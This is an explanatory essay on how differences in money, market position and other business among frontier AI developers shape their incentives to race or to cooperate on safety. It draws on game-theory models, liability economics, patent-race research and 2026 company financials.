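# How unequal stakes among AI developers shape the choice between racing and cooperating on safety

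## Who builds frontier AI, and what each developer stands to win or lose

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, while many of their employees warn that the technology is developing too fast to be safe. Each company therefore has to choose between racing and pacing. Racing means developing as fast as possible, at the expense of safety work where the two conflict. Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

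The companies have very unequal stakes in the choice between racing and cooperating on safety. A firm's stake is what it stands to gain or lose from an outcome, and it differs for winning, being overtaken and a disaster. Researchers disagree about which stakes make a firm dangerous. Some worry most about developers that are behind or short of money, and others about those with the most to lose if a rival overtakes them. A more hopeful view is that large shared stakes can lead rivals to hold back together. Critics respond that safety agreements among large firms mainly shut out small ones.

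Developers differ in how much money they have, how close their best model is to the most capable one, and how much other business they own. These differences don't always go together, since a company can be rich and behind, or have a few dozen staff and billions in the bank. Sorting developers into "big" and "small" therefore does little to resolve this disagreement.

### Money, position and other business

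Google is a large and diversified developer. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion on revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About half of the revenue came from search and $30.7 billion from cloud computing. AI is still a major commitment for the company. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports record capital spending of $51.4 billion for the quarter and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, which means that Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash its operations brought in.

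Meta is in a similar position but reached the frontier later. Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the newly launched Muse Wonder part of the company's "first frontier model" milestone. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Legal settlements cost Meta billions that quarter, and capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

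OpenAI and Anthropic are large too, but nearly everything they have depends on AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Anthropic went public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). By December 4 its shares were 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), which implies a market value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

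OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described the latest money as part of a round that followed a $122 billion raise in March. Forlini put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion, flat for two months. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over twelve months, so it is higher than the roughly $10 billion that OpenAI took in during the third quarter. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at this rate. The harder constraint may be the hundreds of billions of dollars that both it and Anthropic have promised to spend on computing.

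Developers' positions in the race change faster than any of these figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 sold well in September, but GPT-6.2, released in November, did not. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending (what customers pay to call models from their own software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release.

SpaceX entered frontier AI late and with plenty of money. It owns the AI business that Elon Musk started in 2023 as xAI. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered the mid-2026 release of that business's Grok 4.5 alongside new models from OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and passed that of Starlink, its satellite internet service. But Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributed part of that revenue to computing leases and to reported deals with Anthropic and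 Google. A developer that rents computing power to its rivals still earns something when they pull ahead, so it loses less by falling behind.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has no revenue. It had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion more, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), which also gives a valuation of about $30 billion from the year before. The company expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. It had still not launched a product in late August, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) noted, and outsiders cannot tell how far along it is.

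Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in mid-2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia invested in the company in March 2026, and it released its first model that July, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

Mistral, in France, and Moonshot, in China, are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral announced in September 2025 that it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. According to press reports at the end of that year, Moonshot was raising $500 million at a valuation of about $4.3 billion. Both firms were then worth a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic was worth, though these figures are about a year old and valuations in the industry have changed a lot since.

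| Developer | Main source of money | Position in late 2026 | Other business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Its own profits | At the front | Search, advertising, cloud |
| Meta | Its own profits | Recent arrival | Social media advertising |
| Anthropic | Sales and public shareholders | At the front | Almost none |
| OpenAI | Sales and private investors | At the front, with a weak latest release | Almost none |
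| SpaceX | Several businesses and public shareholders | Late entrant | Rockets, Starlink, computing leases |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private investors | Unknown | None |
| Thinking Machines | Private investors | First model in July | None |
| Mistral, Moonshot | Private investors | Behind the leaders | Almost none |

The developers in this table can also be divided into incumbents and challengers. An incumbent has large existing revenue or market value that a rival's success could destroy. A challenger, often younger or smaller, has little existing business to lose. Although Anthropic was founded in 2021, it is already an incumbent by this definition, and it is more exposed than Google because it has no search engine to fall back on.

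### Two games that look alike

Economists use simple games to describe choices like racing and pacing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to race or pace. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for either.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is bad for both players. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

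| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

Swapping the 3s and the 4s gives the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does.

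| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm still does best to race if its rivals race, but it now does best to pace itself if they pace themselves too. There are therefore two equilibria, and doubt about each other keeps the firms out of the better one, where they all pace themselves.

People often confuse the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports on a petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, which says that competitive pressure stops any lab from slowing down alone. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but slowing down alone is a losing move in both games. They differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that every other lab had slowed down, which the petition does not address. OpenAI's chief executive,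 Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest", which is also true in both games.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, discuss why companies make safe products. Customers pay more for them, and unsafe products can lead to court damages and regulatory fines. These incentives are weaker in AI, they argue, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

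When one firm cuts safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. The firms end up in about the same places as before, but with riskier systems, and winning may barely be worth the effort. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but their competition hasn't caused a similar collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this mostly to regulation and liability, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

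The argument assumes that being first is a large advantage, which the authors admit may not be true. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the leader. To study a bad case, the authors also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. The paper therefore gives conditions under which a race to the bottom happens, but does not forecast one.

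Its most useful part is a condition for cooperating. Call A's payoffs *a* when both firms cooperate, *b* when only A does, *c* when only B does and *d* when neither does, and let *t* be the probability A puts on B cooperating. A should cooperate when

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*.

With the assurance-game numbers this becomes 4*t* > 3*t* + (1 − *t*), so A does better by pacing only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pace. With the prisoner's-dilemma numbers no amount of trust is enough. The paper identifies five changes that favor cooperation: more trust (*t*), a better result from mutual cooperation (*a*), a smaller loss from being let down (*b*), a smaller gain from letting the other down (*c*), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (*d*). For example, if both firms come to fear an all-out race more, and *d* drops from 1 to 0.5 in the assurance game,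 the trust each needs falls from a half to a third.

Repeated interaction also encourages cooperation, because a firm that cheats today can expect retaliation later. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would weaken this effect, because there may be few later chances to retaliate. They also concede that in practice safety effort comes in degrees, and that a rival may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word.

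Both tables give the two firms identical payoffs, but the developers described above have different stakes. If firm A has the assurance-game payoffs and firm B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does. A would prefer that both pace, but it knows B will race, so it races too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. One firm with the wrong stakes is enough to prevent the equilibrium in which both pace, so it matters a great deal which firm has them.

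### When a shortcut pays

A simple rule makes the stakes comparable. Imagine a risky shortcut, such as skipping a month of safety tests before training a larger model. A firm that looks only to its own expected gain takes the shortcut when

*q* × *G* > *p* × *V*.

The shortcut raises the firm's chance of being first by *q* and the chance of disaster by *p*. *G* is the difference to the firm between winning and being overtaken, and *V* is what the firm itself would lose in a disaster. If the shortcut adds two percentage points to the chance of being first and a tenth of a point to the chance of disaster, then *q* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.001. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *q* for a real decision.

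| Firm | *G* | *V* | *q* × *G* | *p* × *V* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | $100 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $5 million | Races |
| Incumbent, existing business safe from rivals | $100 billion | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| Incumbent that would lose $1 trillion if overtaken | $1.1 trillion | $2 trillion | $22 billion | $2 billion | Races |

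The startup would take the shortcut even if that added almost 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because it has only $5 billion to lose. The safe incumbent would accept an increase of at most 0.1 points. The threatened incumbent would accept up to 1.1 points, even though it would lose as much in a disaster as the safe incumbent.

A high valuation can make a firm either more careful or more willing to race, because a disaster could wipe out that value and so could a better rival. The $2 trillion incumbent in the table is indifferent between racing and holding back while its existing business is safe, so the prospect of losing any of that business to a rival would lead it to race. With the same $100 billion prize, a firm with $4 trillion to lose in a disaster would race only if being overtaken would also cost it more than another $100 billion, or 2.5% of its value. Anthropic's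 $2.2 trillion valuation rests almost entirely on its models, so a better rival could plausibly destroy a far larger share than that. Google's loss is harder to estimate, because a rival's assistant might take over much of search or leave most of it alone.

*V* excludes the harm to everyone else. Suppose the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. The shortcut then carries an expected cost of $10 billion, of which the startup counts $5 million and the incumbent $2 billion. The hazard externality is the part that a firm's speed imposes on others and that the firm ignores. Lawsuits could shift some of it back to the firm, but Askell and colleagues note that a company that can lose no more than it is able to pay will tend to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

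The rule also takes *q* as fixed, although a firm gains less from a shortcut if its rivals take it too, and it ignores founders and staff who care about more than the share price. Still, it helps show where people disagree. Those who worry about weak or trailing developers think a small *V* is the deciding factor. Those who worry about incumbents think *G* is much larger than it looks, because it includes the business a rival would destroy. The case for cooperation depends on *V* being large for every leading firm, and on each firm believing that about the others. Critics of safety agreements, including the ones that several large developers joined in 2026, suspect that members also profit from keeping challengers out, a gain the rule does not include.

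## The view that developers who are behind or thinly funded take the most risk

A developer that is behind can catch up by cutting safety work, and a developer with little money cannot pay for the harm it causes. People who worry most about weak developers usually have both problems in mind, though a developer can have one without the other.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

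A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a working AI. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team loses if a rival wins. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost the race has high enmity even if it has no hostility toward its rival.

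Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only with a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It overtakes when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses

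*s* = Δ ÷ *e*,

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. This matches the paper's own formula. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, start from the same payoffs to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits.

If a leader is 0.2 ahead of a runner-up with an enmity of 0.9 and begins with complete safety, the runner-up can win with a safety level of 0.79, which is far better for it than the 0.1 it would get by losing. The leader responds by cutting its own safety to 0.98, the runner-up cuts again, and they continue until the leader reaches about 0.22. To overtake now, the runner-up would have to go below 0.02, which would make disaster so likely that it would do better by losing. By then the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 78%. A runner-up with an enmity of 0.3 stops much earlier, when the leader's safety is still about 0.67.

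| Lead | Leader's safety if the runner-up's enmity is 0.3 | Leader's safety if the runner-up's enmity is 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.44 |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity for simplicity, but the derivation of their formula uses only the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's. Even a leader that didn't care who won would cut its safety to 0.22 in this example, because at every step it can win with 0.2 more safety than the runner-up could.

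Company size doesn't appear in the formula either. A small firm matters only if it is close behind and would lose a lot by coming second. Still, small firms may often have high enmity, as the three imaginary firms from the shortcut example show. If a disaster would leave a firm with nothing, its enmity is *G* (the difference between winning and being overtaken) divided by what the firm would be worth if it won.

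| Runner-up | Worth if overtaken | Worth if it wins | Enmity | Safety of a leader 0.2 ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startup | $5 billion | $105 billion | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Incumbent, existing business safe from rivals | $2 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 0.05 | 1 |
| Incumbent that would lose $1 trillion if overtaken | $1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 0.52 | 0.38 |

A startup is the most dangerous rival because it owns little besides its chance of winning. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the view, though a threatened incumbent is also dangerous.

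Weak teams are also less careful themselves, at least when each team knows only its own capability. With *n* teams, each then chooses

*s* = *c* ÷ (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses only 0.2. The weaker team expects to lose anyway, and its low safety costs it something only if it wins.

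Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is 1, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
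| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. If μ, the importance of capability relative to precautions, is 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

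Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no developer knows how capable any developer is, including itself. Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so they are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, although they know less about unreleased ones.

Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model. The runner-up with an enmity of 0.9 has a safety level of about 0.02, but this low level does no damage because the runner-up loses. Real developers release their AI systems even when they come second, so the model may understate the danger from developers that are behind.

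### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

As Bova and colleagues point out, the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. In practice, a firm can't pay out more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this limit affects the incentives of judgment-proof firms, which are those that can't pay in full the damages they owe.

Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. A $20 million precaution that removes the risk is clearly worth taking. But a firm with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. A firm would need about $2 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

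Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Full insurance against the $10 billion loss would cost $100 million at a fair price, and $98 million of that would go toward harm the firm would never have had to pay for.

A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the type of legal liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the $20 million precaution only halved the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, a firm would need about $4 billion in assets to find it worthwhile. Under a negligence rule that required the precaution, taking it would free the firm from all liability, so $2 billion would be enough. Shavell therefore expects the judgment-proof problem to be milder under negligence, although the poorest firms would still take too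 little care.

Oil drilling in Texas provides real-world evidence. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not cover from their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then produced less and did much less environmental harm. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many of the small firms with the worst records left the industry, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production. The insurance rule would probably have made less difference if small drillers had been careless only because they lacked skill.

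In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers which AI developers could survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could, but many startups probably could not, because they own mainly software and know-how, and their staff can leave for a competitor. Safe Superintelligence will have raised about $12 billion once Nvidia's investment is complete, so even if it had spent none of that, it couldn't pay the bill without new investors.

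These judgments go out of date quickly. Trout counted Anthropic among the startups that such a bill might bankrupt, while noting that it was the most able of them to raise more money. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and its share offering in November 2026 raised more than that.

The basic argument also leaves out future profits, which owners lose along with current assets when a firm goes bankrupt. Suppose the developer with $200 million in assets has a market value of $5 billion because investors expect it to grow. A 1% chance of losing the company is then an expected loss of $50 million for its owners, so the $20 million precaution is worth buying after all. Few businesses have valuations as far above their assets as AI startups do, so the smallest drillers may be a poor guide to AI startups.

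Large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell gives explosions, oil spills and releases of radioactive material as examples. The $2 trillion incumbent has far more reason to be careful than a startup, but in the $10 trillion disaster imagined earlier, it would still ignore four-fifths of the harm.

A company's value before a disaster may also be a poor measure of what it can pay afterwards. Investors would lose confidence in Anthropic's models just when victims were claiming compensation, whereas Google could keep paying from its search profits. Two developers with the same market value can therefore differ greatly in how judgment-proof they are.

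Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main one but concluded that it wasn't. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and he puts more weight on the race for market share. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it fits the size of the prizes, since a founder who hopes to win hundreds of billions of dollars will not worry much about $20 billion.

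### Running out of money

A firm that is about to fail has even less to lose. Suppose a startup will be worth $10 billion if it catches up with its rivals and nothing if it doesn't. If it tests its next model properly, it has a 10% chance of catching up. A rushed launch raises this to 20% but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that costs other people $50 billion. Rushing doubles the company's expected value to its owners, from $1 billion to $2 billion, but has an expected cost to everyone else of $2.5 billion.

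The owners ignore the disaster because it leaves them no worse off than an ordinary bankruptcy. A healthy company worth $100 billion would refuse the same launch, because an extra 10% chance of $10 billion is worth $1 billion, while a 5% chance of losing the company costs $5 billion.

The desire to survive can make a firm more careful or less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because it earns too little or because it has to pay for an accident. When accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient. When poor earnings are the main threat, it takes even less care than the judgment-proof argument predicts, since spending money on safety brings it closer to bankruptcy.

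Trout thinks that many AI startups fear poor earnings most and worry less about a catastrophic accident. They spend their investors' money quickly and have to show rapid progress to raise more. If they stall, they may have to close or sell themselves to an owner that will push harder.

Studies of pollution suggest that financial trouble changes how firms behave. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American firms that went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded the water pollution limits in their permits 50% more often. After they filed, the rate returned to its earlier level. Because the same firms got worse and then better, the explanation can't simply be that badly run companies both pollute more and go broke more often.

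Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills when their cash flow fell. Spills were related to current and past cash flow but not to future cash flow, which suggests that the shortage of money came first. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed firms' finances, spills rose when money became scarcer and fell when firms had more to spend.

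It's less clear how far this applies to AI. A factory short of cash may put off repairing a pipe, whereas a frontier developer's most expensive precaution is often delay. Whether a startup can afford to delay depends on how soon it needs to impress investors, so the date of its next funding round may be a better guide to its incentives than the amount it has in the bank. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has billions of dollars to spend and no customers waiting for a product, so it may be under less pressure to release one soon.

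Customers could make startups more careful. A young company without a reputation needs to earn trust, and banks or hospitals will not buy a model that keeps making mistakes. Trout accepts that competition encourages work on everyday reliability, because a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business. But he thinks guarding against a rare catastrophe brings no reliable advantage over competitors. Some startups also avoid responsibility to their customers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes how companies selling AI legal services, many of them young and short of funds, often limit their liability in their terms of service.

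### When those behind give up

A developer can also be too far behind to bother racing. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players competing for a prize that only one can win. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect its behavior, it does so only in the first stage of the race. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. Once these factors clearly favor one player, the other has little reason to keep spending.

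Armstrong and colleagues' formula similarly implies that if the runner-up's enmity is 0.9, a leader at least 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. A desperate rival that is far enough behind has no effect on the leader.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a slight lead can be enough to keep a competitor out and end the race almost immediately, but competition becomes vigorous again if the follower has a chance to jump ahead. Whether a trailing AI developer keeps competing therefore depends largely on whether a single breakthrough could put it in the lead.

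Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) combines desperation and discouragement in one model. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a race, and only the one in front can win the prize. Each can make steady progress or take a gamble that may move it forward or back. The follower always gambles, however poor the odds, until it falls so far behind that it drops out. It has little to lose by falling further back, because it was already losing and can always quit, while a lucky jump could put it in front. The leader never gambles if gambling is worse on average than steady progress.

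On this view, developers would be most reckless when they are behind but still in contention. The larger the prize relative to the cost of staying in, the longer the follower keeps taking risks before it quits. The prizes in AI are huge, so developers may keep taking risks when they are so far behind that a drug company would have given up on a patent.

However, Liu's gamble affects only a player's own progress. It could represent an unproven training method that threatens nobody except the company's investors. It supports the view that laggards are dangerous only if it involves skipping safety work or releasing something that might harm outsiders.

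Developers who are discouraged by falling behind may still act unsafely. In a laboratory patent race, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested the most when tied and the least when behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that competitive pressure can make unsafe choices attractive even when the player stands to lose from the risk.

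Being behind does not seem to have discouraged AI developers much so far. Meta and SpaceX entered late, which gives other developers good reason to believe they can catch up. However, both had other large businesses to pay for the attempt, which most startups lack.

On this view, the most dangerous developer would be close behind the leader, short of money and without any other business. None of the companies compared earlier clearly fits. The smaller ones either trail the leaders or have not shown how close they are. OpenAI has more reason than most to fear being overtaken, because it has promised to spend far more on computing than it earns, but its cash and valuation make it an odd example of a weak developer.

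## The view that firms with the most to lose by being overtaken race hardest

OpenAI is easier to understand as an incumbent, like Anthropic and Google. People who worry most about incumbents think the fear of losing that position drives the race more than weak developers' desperation does.

Economists have debated since the 1960s whether established firms or newcomers have more reason to innovate. The answer depends largely on what the established firm expects to happen if it does nothing.

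### What an incumbent will pay to stay in front

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has a weak incentive to invent, because the profits from its new product partly replace the profits from its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose an incumbent and an entrant could each develop a new technology, with these annual profits:

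| | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody develops it | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent develops it | 120 | 0 |
| The entrant develops it | 30 | 50 |

If the incumbent faces no threat, the technology adds only 20 to its profits, while an entrant starting from nothing would gain 50. A secure incumbent therefore has less reason to develop it than an entrant does.

This changes if the entrant will develop the technology unless the incumbent does so first. The incumbent now compares 120 with 30, so it will pay up to 90 to win. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, the incumbent outspends the entrant, patents the technology first and remains a monopolist.

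One firm with the new technology earns 120, but two competing firms earn a combined 80, so the incumbent can outbid the entrant by the 40 in profit that competition would destroy. If the new product attracted so many new customers that the incumbent kept 75 after entry, the two firms would earn a combined 125. The incumbent would then pay at most 45 to win (120 minus 75), less than the entrant's 50. So an AI incumbent should race harder when a rival's model would take its existing customers than when the model would open a separate market.

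Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent might even pay to patent a technology and leave it unused. If the new product added nothing to its profits of 100, keeping the entrant out would still be worth 70. AI developers can't protect themselves this way, because rivals can train similar models. The first developer to build a model gains a temporary advantage and then has to spend again on the next one.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on an unstated assumption that the winner can't sell its patent. If it can, the entrant in the example could win and sell the patent to the incumbent for between 50 and 90. At a price of 70, winning is worth 70 to both firms, because the entrant would receive that amount and the incumbent would avoid paying it. Neither firm has the stronger incentive,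 so the one that is better at research wins.

AI companies do something similar when they do business with their rivals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, so Google would recover part of its losses if Anthropic overtook it.

An incumbent may also move too soon because it knows little about its rival. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht studied an incumbent that doesn't know how much it would cost a challenger to invest. Even a small chance of losing the race leads the incumbent to invest inefficiently early. Safe Superintelligence reveals so little about its progress that larger developers may be in this position.

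### When the newcomer tries harder

Gilbert and Newbery assume that research is predictable, so the firm willing to spend the most is sure to win. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), Reinganum instead assumes that spending more makes an early success more likely but never certain. The incumbent then invests less than the challenger if the winner would capture a large enough share of the new market.

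Suppose the new technology makes the old product worthless, so that the winner earns 120 a year and the loser nothing. Winning rather than losing is now worth 120 a year to both firms. But until one of them succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning 100 a year and the entrant earns nothing. Succeeding a year sooner is therefore worth only 20 to the incumbent and 120 to the entrant, so the entrant has more reason to hurry.

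An incumbent also can't preempt anyone if its past research gives it no head start on the next discovery, as in several earlier models that *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* discusses.

AI research is uncertain, and a breakthrough could make existing products obsolete, so Reinganum's result may apply to some developers, depending on how long their current profits would otherwise last. OpenAI and Anthropic gain little by protecting their current models, which rivals will probably surpass within months. Google's search advertising was much more durable, so the company had a stronger reason to hold back a product that might replace search.

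### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google behaved like a secure incumbent until late 2022. It had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the general public. CNBC reported that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because mistakes could damage its reputation. Chatbots also threatened to replace pages of search results and advertising with a single answer.

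Google's managers soon saw ChatGPT as a danger to the company's search business. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that they had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 that they planned to speed up product reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard made a factual error in promotional material. Google still opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. The manager said the decision had gone to a group of senior leaders.

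This is probably the clearest example of a competitive threat making an AI developer less careful, because Google's competitive position changed much faster than its technology or staff. However, much of Google's earlier caution was about protecting its reputation, and Bard was far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Google also hasn't suffered the collapse its managers feared, perhaps partly because it reacted so quickly.

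Other incumbents have since said they would rather waste money than fall behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse for Meta. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's lead might be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

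A firm can spend heavily to keep its lead without being careless. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent wins by outspending its rival, and an AI developer in that position could spend some of the money on safety tests. The danger arises when more spending can't speed up development enough, and the incumbent has to give up precautions to stay ahead.

### Bills that arrive even if a developer slows down

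Anthropic's filing of November 2, 2026 put its future spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

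At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, not quite enough to cover the next year's commitments. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Fixed bills make it more expensive to slow down. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in revenue and a $70 billion computing bill, and slowing down would reduce its revenue by a fifth. If it could also cut the bill by a fifth, the amount left over would fall from $30 billion to $24 billion, a loss of $6 billion. If the bill is fixed, the amount left over would fall to $10 billion, a loss of $20 billion. A fixed bill also makes racing cheaper, because a developer that has already paid for chips saves nothing by leaving them idle.

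Anthropic has a good reason to sign long contracts anyway, because its short ones cost significantly more. It bought $5.0 billion of computing on short contracts in the third quarter. Rijo reports that the company gave this as a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million.

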